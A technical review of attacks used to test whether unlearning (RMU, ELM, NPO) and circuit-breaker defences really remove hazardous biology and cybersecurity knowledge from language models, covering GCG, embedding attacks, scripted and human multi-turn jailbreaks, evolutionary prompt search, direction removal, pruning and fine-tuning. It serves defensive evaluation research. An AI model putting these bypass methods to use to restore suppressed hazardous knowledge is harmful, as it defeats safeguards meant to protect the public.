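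The white-box attack was enhanced GCG, and the black-box attacks were the Dialogue Injection Attack (DIA) and Crescendo. DIA puts the question after an invented conversation in which the model seems to have already agreed to help. Crescendo holds a real conversation that moves gradually towards the forbidden subject. The versions described in the appendix ran largely from scripts, although Diamant and colleagues introduce both attacks as driven by language models. DIA used the same dialogue for every question. Crescendo used four prepared turns and then the question, and could replace at most two turns depending on how the model replied.

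All three attacks used the same WMDP questions and took the letter with the highest logit as the answer. The study meets the conditions on models, questions and scoring, but the prefix search had a much larger budget than the fixed script.

Enhanced GCG scored highest of the three attacks in 17 of the 20 combinations of model, subject and unlearning method, often by a wide margin. On Llama-3-8B unlearned with OrthoGrad, it raised biology accuracy from 27.42% to 62.45%, a recovered share of 84%. Accuracy was 24.74% under each black-box attack.

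The results for RMU were much flatter:

| Model and subject | Original | After RMU | Enhanced GCG | DIA | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, biology | 69.1% | 25.0% | 28.1% | 25.7% | 24.8% |
| Zephyr-7B, biology | 65.9% | 31.7% | 36.4% | 30.9% | 26.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, cybersecurity | 44.4% | 26.6% | 26.5% | 26.6% | 26.6% |
| Zephyr-7B, cybersecurity | 41.8% | 30.4% | 31.0% | 31.8% | 26.8% |

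On biology, enhanced GCG beat both black-box attacks on both models, so this sign of masking did not appear. On cybersecurity, DIA was 0.8 points ahead of enhanced GCG on Zephyr-7B, and both black-box attacks were 0.1 points ahead on Llama-3-8B. With 1,987 questions, the standard error of each score is about one point, so neither lead is meaningful.

The Llama-3-8B results are weak evidence about RMU in any case, because the training had damaged both models. The version that unlearned cybersecurity scored 23.0% on MMLU, which is worse than guessing. The choice of α may explain the damage. Diamant and colleagues used α = 5 for both versions, whereas RMU's designers used 1,200 for Zephyr-7B. If both figures refer to the retain weight, training did far less to preserve the models' behavior on ordinary text than the designers intended.

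### Black-box scores that look like one repeated letter

Some of the black-box scores are suspiciously similar. On Llama-3-8B unlearned with OrthoGrad, DIA and Crescendo both gave 24.74% accuracy in biology, or 315 correct answers out of 1,273. On the same model unlearned with SimNPO, both gave 24.67%, or 314 correct answers. Two different attacks are unlikely to produce the same number of correct answers if the model's answers depend on the content of each question.

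The model may instead have given the same letter almost every time. Its score would then be roughly the share of questions for which that letter is correct. Diamant and colleagues support this explanation with another experiment, in which they placed a few answered questions of various kinds before each test question. With at least one kind, five of the ten unlearned models again scored 24.67% or 24.74% on biology, and eight scored exactly 25% on the 100 safe biology questions. A model that always answered "B" would also score 25% on the safe questions if their correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters.

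If so, these black-box attacks disrupted the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions at all and didn't test whether the knowledge was still there. DIA was built to draw out harmful text, and Diamant and colleagues adapted it by having the model choose a letter instead of writing a reply. They don't report attack scores for the original models, so their results don't show whether the scripts also harm a model that has all its knowledge.

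The black-box attacks sometimes did worse than no attack. Zephyr-7B unlearned with SimNPO scored 45.6% on biology when asked directly, 27.8% under DIA and 33.5% under Crescendo. Even enhanced GCG lowered its score to 41.4%, which the paper lists as the worst case under attack. A real attacker could ask the question directly, so the worst case should have been at least 45.6%.

Diamant and colleagues infer from GCG's lead that "models are relatively safe without full access". Two mostly scripted attacks are not enough to support a claim that broad. They also provide little evidence about masking in RMU, because a weak black-box attack will do worse than a gradient attack even if the gradients are poor.

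### The exception: ELM on Zephyr-7B

Crescendo was the only black-box attack that clearly beat enhanced GCG. On Zephyr-7B unlearned with ELM, it raised biology accuracy from 26.63% to 54.05%, compared with 49.25% for enhanced GCG and 45.80% for DIA. Its 4.8-point lead over enhanced GCG is more than twice the standard error of the difference, so the choice of questions probably doesn't explain it.

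Gradient masking is a poor explanation, though. Enhanced GCG recovered 58% of the accuracy that ELM had removed, which would be surprising if the gradients gave it no useful direction. Crescendo's lead is also small compared with the variation among the GCG prefixes that Łucki and colleagues found for RMU.

An under-tuned attack is the more likely explanation, because much simpler prompts also beat it. When Diamant and colleagues put a few answered biology questions from MMLU before each WMDP question, the ELM model scored 55.77%, higher than under any of the three attacks. This took no search, yet it outperformed enhanced GCG, which had at least 100 tokens to optimise. ELM's suppression apparently weakens when suitable text precedes the question. The examples helped less the closer they were to the forbidden subject. Safe questions near the WMDP topics gave 47.1%, and questions from WMDP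 itself gave 39.7%.

Diamant and colleagues' attack compared representations at layers 5, 6 and 7 for every unlearning method. RMU changes those layers in Zephyr-7B, but the paper reports no test of whether they were the best choice for ELM. The appendix also omits the number of search steps, so a reader can't tell whether the search had stopped improving.

An evaluator could test the two explanations by starting the gradient search from the MMLU examples or from Crescendo's conversation. If GCG improved on them, the original search had probably started from a poor prompt or ended too soon. If random substitutions improved the prompt and gradient-chosen ones did not, masking would become a serious possibility.

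RMU did not share ELM's weakness. The same kinds of examples lowered the RMU version of Zephyr-7B from 31.7% to between 24.4% and 28.6%. Examples about biology may trigger RMU's noise before the model reaches the question, and Crescendo's approach to the forbidden subject could do the same. A black-box attack designed for RMU would probably need to avoid the subject's usual vocabulary, which none of these prompts was designed to do.

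### Rewording, translation and filler text

In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Jai Doshi and Asa Cooper Stickland had already tested RMU with simple prompts, presenting each question in about 40 ways. They translated questions into 11 languages, rewrote them as poems and conversations, replaced technical terms, added irrelevant text, and placed five answered questions on other subjects before each one.

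On the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B, the best of these prompts was a Hindi translation, which doubled biology accuracy from 14.6% to 29.3%. But Doshi and Stickland counted missing answers as wrong, and their figures imply that translation raised the share of questions the model answered from about 37% to about 91%. Accuracy on the answered questions fell from 39.1% to 32.1%, so the overall gain came from answering more often. Łucki and colleagues obtained 29.9% from the same model without an attack, by taking the answer letter with the highest logit.

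Another of Doshi and Stickland's experiments did recover a moderate amount of the lost performance. They used RMU and Wikipedia articles to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget biology in general. Adding five answered jurisprudence questions to the prompt then raised its score on MMLU's biology subjects from 13.6% to 37.6%, compared with 69.6% for the original model. Accuracy on the questions it answered also rose, from 34.2% to 42.4%, so better formatting doesn't account for the whole gain. They picked the best of 40 prompts, which inflates these figures a little.

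In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) used many of the same prompts on three model families and eight unlearning techniques. To separate formatting from knowledge, they scored each question both by what the model wrote and by which letter had the highest logit.

Only 40% of the RMU model's written answers were a plain letter, and about 40% of those were correct. Jang and colleagues scored every badly formatted answer at 25%, the same as a random guess, which produced an overall accuracy of about 30%. Rewording the questions didn't change the accuracy significantly. The ELM model answered in the right format 90% of the time and also scored about 30%, but adding irrelevant Hindi text before the question raised its accuracy to 57.3%. The original Zephyr-7B scored 66.5%.

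Jang and colleagues conclude that formatting explains many earlier reports of recovered knowledge, and this explanation fits Doshi and Stickland's Hindi translation result well. They also say that RMU removes the targeted knowledge, but the failure of some general-purpose prompts doesn't establish that, and enhanced GCG had already recovered much of the knowledge from Zephyr-7B. Neither study of simple prompts ran a gradient attack, so their results can't show whether using RMU's gradients works less well than a black-box search.

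### An evolutionary search with thousands of attempts

*REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, February 2026) describes a much more persistent black-box attack, in which a language model writes prompts and improves them over several rounds. In the first round, this attacking model writes 1,500 versions of a question. The program sends them to the unlearned model and keeps the 20 most promising, and the attacking model then writes 80 variations on each. Three smaller rounds follow, for a maximum of 4,220 prompts per question. The search stops as soon as a prompt succeeds.

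REBEL doesn't need weights, activations or gradients. For questions with written answers, a second language model scores how much of the hidden answer each reply reveals. For WMDP, REBEL's code uses the probability of the correct option, so the attacker needs access to output probabilities as well as text. In both cases the attacker has to know the right answer in advance, which makes REBEL more useful for testing a model than for learning something from it.

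Rybak and colleagues tested RMU only on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictional authors, using a Llama model with one billion parameters. When asked directly, the RMU model revealed the answer to one of 400 questions (0.25%). Sampling 1,000 replies per question raised this to 1.75%, and REBEL raised it to 16.5%. Across the seven unlearning methods tested on this benchmark, REBEL's success rate ranged from 8.25% to 60%.

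REBEL evidently found prompts that RMU's noise didn't disrupt. In one printed example, the model answered the original question with a string of random letters but answered REBEL's prompt with a fluent sentence. It is less clear whether that sentence came from memory. The hidden fact was that a fictional author was LGBTQ+, and REBEL's prompt asked how he explored his identity and the challenges he faced in his community, so a model that had never heard of him might have given the same reply. Running the search on a model that never learned about these fictional authors would show how often this happens, and such a model is easy to obtain because the authors don't exist.

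Rybak and colleagues used 100 biology questions from WMDP to attack six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, none of them made with RMU. Two of the methods, IDKNLL and IDKDPO, train a model to say that it doesn't know. UNDIAL trains it to imitate its own predictions with the unwanted words made less likely. GradDiff trains it to do worse on text it should forget and better on text it should retain.

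| Unlearning method | No attack | Any of 1,000 samples | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDKNLL | 32% | 66% | 93% |
| UNDIAL | 26% | 51% | 85% |
| IDKDPO | 28% | 58% | 69% |
| NPO | 25% | 44% | 60% |
| SimNPO | 22% | 26% | 33% |
| GradDiff | 21% | 24% | 31% |

The highest figures probably overstate how much knowledge survived. A question counts as recovered if any of up to 4,220 prompts makes the correct letter the most probable, and a model that changes its answer with the wording will sometimes pick the correct letter by luck. The attacking model can also steer the choice, because its instructions include adding keywords unique to the correct answer. In one printed example, the new question is about a different property from the original. A simple control would be to run the same search for a wrong option. If that succeeded nearly as often, the success rates would mostly measure how easily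 a prompt can push the model towards a chosen letter.

REBEL doesn't include a white-box attack, and comparing its results with one from another study can be misleading. On Llama-3-8B, Diamant and colleagues reached 54.2% against NPO and 60.1% against SimNPO with enhanced GCG, while REBEL's success rates were 60% and 33%. These figures suggest masking in NPO and none in SimNPO, although the two methods are closely related and neither injects noise. But the two studies attacked different unlearned models. Diamant and colleagues also needed one prefix to work on all 1,273 questions, whereas REBEL allowed thousands of attempts at each of 100 questions.

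### Human testers against RMU

Human testers have had more success against RMU than scripted conversations have. Li, who also led the work that introduced RMU, Han and colleagues (2024) employed experienced testers to attack an RMU version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct through a chat window in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. The team rewrote 43 multiple-choice WMDP biology questions to require written answers, so the testers couldn't succeed by pushing the model towards a letter.

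The testers' success rate was 39.6 percentage points higher than that of the best automated attack, a difference of about 17 questions. It was 25.6 points higher than the combined rate for all six automated attacks, which counts a question as recovered if any of them worked. The paper shows the absolute rates only on a chart, but it reports that the testers did worse against RMU than against any of the refusal-based and similar defences, where their lowest rate was 51.7%. Their rate against RMU was therefore between about 40% and 52%.

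The six automated attacks included two white-box ones, standard GCG and AutoPrompt. Human testers who saw only the model's replies therefore beat attacks that used gradients, on the same model and questions. The conditions were far from equal, however, which limits how much this result suggests gradient masking. The testers spent 240 hours in total, could choose which questions to attempt, and could hold long conversations. 85.7% of their successes took more than one turn. The automated attacks ran with default settings and had a single turn. Standard GCG was also a poor choice for RMU because its objective was mismatched.

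DERTA trains a model to refuse, even partway through a harmful reply. It injects no noise, so it gives some idea of how large the gap between human testers and automated attacks would be without noise. On 240 harmful requests, the testers succeeded against DERTA 87.9% of the time, and GCG, the best of the six automated attacks, succeeded 35.0% of the time. That lead of 52.9 points is larger than the testers' lead on RMU, so people seem to beat these automated attacks by a wide margin whether or not a defence injects noise. This is only a rough check, because the two experiments used different questions, time limits and grading, and Li, Han and colleagues caution against comparing their success rates.

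The human result is still a problem for RMU's defenders because the model, unlike the Llama versions in the 2026 stress test, had kept its general ability, and the attackers had the kind of access that RMU's designers expected. Most of the testers had no specialist background in biology. In a later survey, one tester described RMU as very strong against prompts with obvious keywords or fictional framing, but weaker against indirect reasoning and conversations that built up gradually. Because a multi-turn conversation can carry hints, a control model that never had the knowledge would again help to show whether testers had recovered knowledge from the model or suggested the answers to it.

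### A fairer test of RMU

On the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B, the evidence is against gradient masking. The highest biology score from a black-box attack in these studies was 30.9%, under DIA, which was lower than the model's score without an attack. Enhanced GCG, a white-box attack, reached 36.4% when Diamant and colleagues ran it and 53.9% when Łucki and colleagues did. But Łucki and colleagues had designed their attack for RMU, while the black-box attacks were general-purpose, so the comparison favored the white-box attack.

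On the Llama version that human testers attacked, the comparison favored the testers instead, because they could adapt to RMU as they went, while GCG used a target that didn't suit RMU. Li, Han and colleagues published that model's weights, so an evaluator could run enhanced GCG on it with the same 43 questions and grade the written answers the same way.

A larger test could compare REBEL's search with enhanced GCG on the public Zephyr-7B model. Each search would use a small set of WMDP questions to find one prefix, and would run until it stopped improving. The evaluator would then score both prefixes on the remaining questions, and repeat the test on an NPO version of the model to see whether any advantage of the black-box search was specific to RMU.

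## Embedding-space attacks and the circuit-breaker re-evaluation

Searching over tokens is hard even on a model with no defence, so a failed prompt search is difficult to interpret. In an embedding-space attack, the attacker avoids this search by adding a few input vectors to the prompt and adjusting them freely, whether or not they match any entry in the vocabulary.

Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, used this attack on models with published weights. If e stands for the vectors of the user's request, v for the added vectors and y for the target reply, each step of their attack is

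new v = v − η × sign(gradient of L(e, v, y) with respect to v)

L is the same kind of loss that GCG uses. The step size η is the same for every coordinate because the attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry. Schwinn and colleagues compared five ways of following the gradient and found that using the sign was the most stable.

GCG uses the gradient to estimate the effect of replacing one whole token with another. In an embedding attack, the gradient describes the small change that the attacker actually makes. Schwinn and colleagues also set no limit on how far the vectors may move, so their attack is the nearest language-model equivalent of an unbounded image attack, which should always succeed. When they optimised separate vectors for each request, the attack succeeded in at least 99.4% of cases against four chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests, and the chatbots began to comply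 after nine steps on average.

People who use a model over the internet can send only text, so they can't run this attack. An evaluator can use it to check whether a defence holds when the search is easy.

### Circuit breakers

The best-documented embedding attack on a defence related to RMU concerns circuit breakers, which Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, present as an extension of RMU. Andy Zou had also led the work on GCG. Their main method, representation rerouting, trains a model on harmful replies and on ordinary conversations. Let r be an internal representation in the model being trained and r₀ the corresponding representation in the original model. The two parts of the loss are

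rerouting loss (harmful text) = max(0, cosine similarity of r and r₀)

retain loss (ordinary text) = ‖r − r₀‖

The rerouting loss reaches zero when the new representation is at right angles to the old one, so representations need not converge on one point, as they do when RMU is applied to forbidden text. Zou and colleagues also tried RMU's loss, but training failed to converge.

RMU is meant to remove a model's knowledge of a subject, while circuit breakers are meant only to stop a model from producing harmful output and may leave all its knowledge in place. An attack that elicits harmful output therefore defeats a circuit breaker, but it doesn't contradict any claim that the knowledge is gone.

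Zou and colleagues tested the method on two chat models with HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. The table shows how often four of the attacks they ran succeeded before and after they added circuit breakers. In the prefilling attack, the attacker writes the opening of a compliant reply and lets the model continue. In PAIR, a second language model writes prompts and improves them using the target model's replies.

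| Attack | Mistral-7B, before | Mistral-7B, after | Llama-3-8B, before | Llama-3-8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Embedding attack | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |

Zou and colleagues called the embedding attack unrealistically strong and took its low success rates as evidence of robustness. But in their own results, the attack succeeded only 80.4% of the time on Llama-3 without circuit breakers, even with no limit on its vectors. This suggests that it was poorly tuned even for an ordinary model.

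On Mistral, the circuit breakers also reversed the ranking of two attacks. The embedding attack had beaten PAIR by 22.6 points on the original model, but PAIR, which needs no gradients, was 7.6 points ahead on the defended one. An evaluator would expect this pattern from masked gradients, but the match is only partial, because PAIR's success rate also fell by two thirds and the ranking didn't reverse on Llama-3.

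### From 15.7% and 9.6% to 100%

Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, repeated the embedding attack with a different optimiser and a different starting point for the vectors, and generated many replies to each request instead of one. These changes raised the success rate from 15.7% on Mistral and 9.6% on Llama-3 to 100% on both. The attack also reached 100% on both models without circuit breakers.

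Generating many replies changed the scoring as well as the attack. If one harmful reply among many is enough to count a request as broken, even a weak attack can score highly. For example, if each reply independently had a 5% chance of success, 100 replies would include at least one success 99.4% of the time. The rise to 100% therefore doesn't show how much the new optimiser and starting point contributed on their own.

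Counting any success is still reasonable for a defence meant to prevent harmful output, because anyone with the weights can generate as many replies as they like. Schwinn and colleagues had seen a similar jump in earlier work on refusal training, where prompting the model repeatedly during the optimisation raised the attack success rate from 68.5% to 100%.

The controls show that the improved attack works on ordinary models. They don't show how much protection remains, because when every model scores 100%, the score can't distinguish a defended model from an undefended one. The number of steps or replies needed for a first success would be more informative. If circuit breakers multiplied that number by ten, they would still slow an attacker, though not enough to stop a determined person with the weights. Schwinn and Geisler regard the unconstrained attack as a sanity check, and passing it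 would not have established that the defence was robust to prompts.

### Masked gradients or an under-tuned attack

The new attack still followed the defended model's gradients, so those gradients can't have been useless everywhere. They may have been uninformative near the original starting point and useful elsewhere. If so, moving the starting point took the search out of a flat region. Both explanations would then be partly right, because the defence created that region and a better-tuned attack would have avoided it.

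A gain from changing the optimiser is ambiguous for a similar reason. Ordinary gradient descent takes steps in proportion to the gradient, so it barely moves if a defence makes the gradient a thousand times smaller. An optimiser that uses only the gradient's signs still takes steps of the same size. A large gain from switching to it could therefore come from shrunken gradients, which are a mild form of masking, or from a badly chosen step size.

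A mismatch between the attack's objective and its goal may also have contributed. Prefilling gives the attacker the target opening without any search, yet it succeeded on less than 5% of requests to the defended models. As with RMU, making the model begin the target reply wasn't enough to make it finish. Zou and colleagues saw why in one prefilled reply on Llama-3, where the representations began to turn away from their original direction while the model was still reading the supplied opening. Generating many replies could have compensated for this mismatch, because some vectors that produce the opening may also avoid the circuit breaker.

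Zou and colleagues also tested a defence that leaves the model's gradients unchanged. Instead of retraining the model, they attached a small classifier that read its representations and stopped the reply if any token looked harmful. The attacker didn't know about the classifier. With the better version of this defence, the embedding attack succeeded 13.0% of the time on Mistral and 12.2% on Llama-3, close to the rates for circuit breakers. A success rate this low can therefore occur without gradient masking, simply because the attack's loss doesn't include the classifier.

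An evaluator could separate these explanations by running all four combinations of old and new optimiser with old and new starting point, using one reply per request. At the original starting point, the evaluator could also measure the gradient in the defended and undefended models, then compare a small step along it with random steps of the same length. Masking would be the better explanation if the gradient step lowered the loss more than random steps in the undefended model but not in the defended one. If the gradient step lowered the loss equally in both, the original attack probably had the wrong step size or too few steps. If the loss fell but the reply still broke down, the problem would be the objective.

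### A text attack on the same defence

The embedding result did not show whether ordinary text could also defeat circuit breakers. Nasr and colleagues answered that question in *The Attacker Moves Second*, which appeared in October 2025 and at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Of the twelve defences they tested, only circuit breakers worked by changing internal representations. The others included protective instructions, filters, hidden test signals and training against malicious instructions in documents. None of the twelve was an unlearning method, so the study has no result for RMU.

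The researchers used reinforcement learning to attack circuit breakers. They trained a language model to write attack prompts, scoring each prompt by the defended model's reply and updating the attacking model's weights so that it wrote better ones. The attack doesn't need the defended model's gradients. It succeeded on 100% of the HarmBench requests, and the researchers checked by hand that their attacks weren't just exploiting mistakes by the automatic grader.

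Zou and colleagues trained circuit breakers on harmful requests and replies, and presented the method as one that doesn't need examples of attacks. Nasr and colleagues group it with defences that train on known attacks and treat the result as a failure to generalise from them, which doesn't fit well. The failure is more serious for Zou and colleagues because they had argued that blocking the representations behind harmful output would work whatever prompt the attacker used.

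The result shows that working prompts exist in ordinary text, including for requests on which GCG had failed, but not that circuit breakers hid those prompts by spoiling the gradients. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to succeed against each defence, and their main discussion gives only the reinforcement-learning result for circuit breakers. They ran both kinds of attack on RPO, a defence that adds a protective instruction and leaves the model unchanged. The gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time and reinforcement learning 98%. If a gradient attack run with the same effort on circuit breakers fell far short of 100%, masking would become a more plausible explanation than the general difficulty of searching over text.

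### Embedding attacks on unlearned models

Schwinn and colleagues also used embedding attacks to try to recover knowledge from models unlearned by methods other than RMU. One was a version of Llama-2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The team wrote 55 questions with short answers. The original model answered 34.5% of them correctly and the unlearned model 3.6%. The best embedding attack raised the unlearned model's accuracy to 30.9%, recovering 88% of what it had lost.

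That share overstates the attack's success, because the 30.9% counts a question as recovered if the correct answer appears in any of several outputs, including text decoded from the model's middle layers, while the original model had only one try. Sampling 100 replies from the unlearned model, without optimised vectors, produced the correct answer to 27.8% of the questions. Evidently, repeated sampling alone could recover much of the knowledge, and optimising vectors with gradients added little.

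Adding more vectors made the attack less successful. One optimised vector shared across the question set recovered the right answer from the final layer for 25.5% of the questions, compared with 16.4% for twenty vectors. Schwinn and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, although on an image classifier, a larger budget that lowers success would suggest masked gradients. Their loss rewards only an affirmative opening, so with more vectors the search gets better at producing that opening but not the answer. Sharing one set of vectors across all questions also worked better than optimising separate vectors for each, which supports their explanation.

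*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* later tested RMU, using eleven attacks on versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had unlearned biology. Unlike the earlier embedding attack, the one in this paper changes the vectors of a fixed instruction that precedes every question, and it limits the size of the change. Because of this limit, a result below 100% would not suggest masking the way it does for an unlimited attack.

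The paper gives these scores on the WMDP biology questions for RMU and for representation rerouting, the circuit-breaker method, when used for unlearning:

| Model | No attack | Best of five prompt attacks | Best of six tampering attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |

For RMU, the recovered share is about 18% for the best prompt attack and 70% for the best tampering attack. The 57% can't be attributed to embeddings, because the six tampering attacks also include changes to later activations, pruning and fine-tuning, and the researchers found fine-tuning especially effective. They show each attack's result only in a chart.

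A longer prompt search might have closed some of the gap between 34% and 57%, so bad gradients may not explain all the knowledge that the prompt attacks missed. The two gradient-guided prompt attacks ran for at most 50 rounds, a tenth of the usual length for GCG, while the embedding attack used 600 backward passes.

Among the 65 unlearned models in the study, those more vulnerable to the embedding attack also tended to be more vulnerable to prompts. This supports using embedding attacks as an early warning of weaknesses that a prompt search might find later. The correlation is weaker evidence than 65 independent models would provide, because 64 of the models are checkpoints from eight training methods.

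### Answers the model never knew

An embedding attack with complete freedom can make a model write text that it never learned. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, demonstrated this with TOFU, the benchmark about fictional authors. They took models that had never trained on TOFU, models that had, and models that had trained on it and then unlearned it by one of seven methods. RMU was not among them. For each question they optimised vectors until the model produced the reference answer, doubling the number of vectors whenever the search failed. The table gives the average number they needed:

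| Model's history | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on TOFU | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Trained on TOFU | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Trained on TOFU, then unlearned | 3.06 to 3.40 | 3.11 to 3.33 |

If the attack measured knowledge, models never trained on the answers should have been much harder to attack, but Chen and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any two training histories. The Llama-2 result is stronger evidence than the Llama-3 result, because Llama-3 came out after TOFU and its original training data might have included some of it.

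They also made models write random strings of characters, which no model could have learned. One optimised vector was enough for 150 characters, and ten were enough for more than 400. Each character came from a set of 94 and so carries about 6.6 bits, which makes about 2,600 bits for 400 characters. A key to all 1,273 biology questions in WMDP, at 2 bits per answer letter, needs only 2,546 bits. Limiting an attack to a few vectors therefore doesn't prevent cheating, though the result doesn't show that ten vectors are enough to cheat on the whole benchmark, because writing out a memorised string is easier than matching each letter to its question.

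Chen and colleagues conclude that these attacks are too powerful to audit unlearning. Their evidence fully supports this for attacks that, like theirs, use the correct answer as the target. In that case the attacker supplies the answer and the optimisation stores it in the vectors. A survey by Ren and colleagues extends the objection to embedding attacks generally and says that Schwinn and colleagues optimised towards the correct answer. But Schwinn and colleagues deliberately chose targets that didn't reveal the answer. For the Harry Potter questions, they had GPT-4 write openings without the answers and checked them by hand, and for TOFU they used the same uninformative opening every time.

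The objection also applies differently to circuit breakers than to unlearning. A circuit breaker has failed if an attack makes the model write a harmful reply, wherever the content came from, although attackers would learn nothing from a reply they had supplied in full. An unlearning evaluation has to establish whether the answer came from the model or from the attack, so even a 100% success rate under an unlimited attack can't by itself show that the model retained any knowledge.

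### Controls for injected answers

Held-out questions are the most practical control, as they are for prompts, because vectors optimised on some questions can't contain the answers to others. Schwinn and colleagues optimised on a quarter of the Harry Potter questions and recovered 28.6% of the answers to the rest, nearly the same as the 30.9% on questions used in the search. The test set had only about 42 questions, but a drop to the unlearned model's 3.6% would have been obvious. The tampering study used the same control for RMU, optimising its embedding attack on 64 WMDP questions that it left out of the final score.

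Even on held-out questions, optimised vectors can improve a model's score without recovering unlearned knowledge, by teaching it to follow the answer format or to handle multiple-choice questions better. In the tampering study, the best prompt attack raised the original model's score from 70% to 75%, although there was no unlearning to undo. Some of RMU's rise from 26% to 34% may have the same cause. Evaluators should therefore report an attack's effect on both the original and the unlearned model.

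A model that never learned the subject would be an even better control. If the same attack, optimised on the same questions, raises that model's held-out score by 3 points and the unlearned model's by 20, most of the difference comes from knowledge that unlearning left behind. Such a model is easy to find for TOFU, but for WMDP a developer would have to train a comparable model on text that excludes the dangerous material, which costs far more.

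With these controls, an unlimited embedding attack would be a good test of gradient masking on the RMU version of Zephyr-7B. Every string of tokens is also a string of vectors, so the best set of vectors must do at least as well as the best text prefix of the same length in the same position. The model scores 53.9% on WMDP biology with Łucki and colleagues' prefix, so an embedding search that started elsewhere and stopped at 35%, say, would have missed a known solution. The evaluator could then start a second search from the vectors of that prefix and measure the gradients at both starting points to see whether RMU had flattened the region where the first search stopped.

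## Recovering the knowledge from activations and weights

Gradient masking can explain a failed prompt attack only if the model still holds the knowledge. An evaluator can check this without finding a prompt, by altering the model's activations or weights and asking the questions again. Łucki and colleagues did this with the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B and with their own NPO and DPO versions. They also tried to read answers directly from the models' intermediate layers. These were the scores on the WMDP biology questions:

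| Method | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Removing one direction per layer | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Fine-tuning on ten retain-set examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Pruning | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Reading the best intermediate layer | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |

The original model scored 64.4%. For RMU, the recovered share was 101% with direction removal, 92% with fine-tuning, 70% with pruning and 6% with layer reading.

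### Removing a direction

Direction removal leaves every weight as it was. Łucki and colleagues ran the original and unlearned models on questions written from the forget texts and averaged each layer's outputs. The difference between the two averages gives the direction in which unlearning pushes that layer's representations. Let r be a vector of length 1 in this direction. While the unlearned model runs, the attacker replaces each representation h at that layer with

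h − (h·r)r

The product h·r measures how far h extends along r, so the subtraction removes that part of h and keeps the rest. RMU is especially vulnerable to this because it trains the model to push its activations on all forbidden text towards a single vector. Removing the directions at layers 5, 6 and 7, the layers RMU had modified, recovered all the lost accuracy and hardly changed the model's MMLU score.

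Removing the direction at layer 7 alone still gave 56.7%, a recovered share of 78%. This result is hard to reconcile with the idealised model of Dang and colleagues, in which a forbidden token's representation is c·u plus a small random error ε. In the question whose activations Łucki and colleagues examined, the noise began before the answer options. If ε were random, removing the noise direction would leave the later layers with almost no information about those options. Since the model could usually answer again, ε must carry much of the information the later layers need.

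The best result requires the original model, but Łucki and colleagues also estimated the directions from the unlearned model alone, by comparing its activations on forbidden and harmless text. This gave at most 54.6%, and MMLU fell to 53.7%.

Arditi and Chughtai had already tried a simpler version in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal note on a few days' work with the same Zephyr-7B model. They calculated one direction for biology and one for cybersecurity from only the last token of a handful of prompts, and removed both throughout the network. The model wrote coherently again and regained about 71% of the accuracy it had lost on biology and 45% on cybersecurity. Its answers still differed from the original model's, and Arditi and Chughtai concluded that RMU works partly by injecting noise, a shallow mechanism, and partly by a deeper one.

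They suggested that RMU had repurposed some of the model's neurons to write noise, so those neurons no longer made their old contribution. Their preliminary tests were inconclusive. The later result of 64.7% on biology leaves little for a deeper mechanism to explain. The 29% that was not recovered was probably missed because one direction was used for the whole network, when each layer needed its own.

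*Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* (2026), a forum post, describes the same test on an RMU version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Direction removal raised the model's biology score from 28.0% to 53.9%, compared with 73.2% for the original model, while removing random directions had no significant effect. In a small sample of questions that the model got right only after the intervention, its reasoning supported the chosen letter in only 40% of answers. The figure was 63% for questions it had got right all along, so some of the bad reasoning was there before the intervention.

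### Pruning and fine-tuning

Pruning sets selected weights to zero. Łucki and colleagues scored how much each weight mattered to the unlearned model on the forget text and on MMLU, then pruned those that mattered only on the forget text. In a model that has learned to suppress a subject, many of these weights suppress it. For RMU, pruning removed 0.9% of the weights and lowered the MMLU score by less than a point.

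Fine-tuning continues training on new text. Łucki and colleagues used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights frozen. Their ten examples came from a collection of general biology papers that excludes the forget texts. A thousand such examples fully restored the biology scores of all three models. Five examples from the forget set raised the RMU model's biology score to 62.4%. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, likewise found that training on public medical articles could lead an unlearned model to produce harmful knowledge again.

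The training text doesn't need to be about biology. In the forum experiments on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, fine-tuning the RMU model on school maths problems raised its biology score from 28.1% to 69.5%, a recovered share of 92%, while MMLU fell by 3 points. Maths problems contain no virology, so the gain did not come from learning new facts about the subject.

### Why the layers look empty

The low figure for layer reading comes from a method called the logit lens, which converts the representation after an intermediate layer into scores for the vocabulary. The model normally does this only after its last layer. Whichever of A, B, C and D scores highest counts as the answer. In the original Zephyr-7B, correct answers became readable at layer 19. In the RMU model, accuracy stayed close to guessing at every layer.

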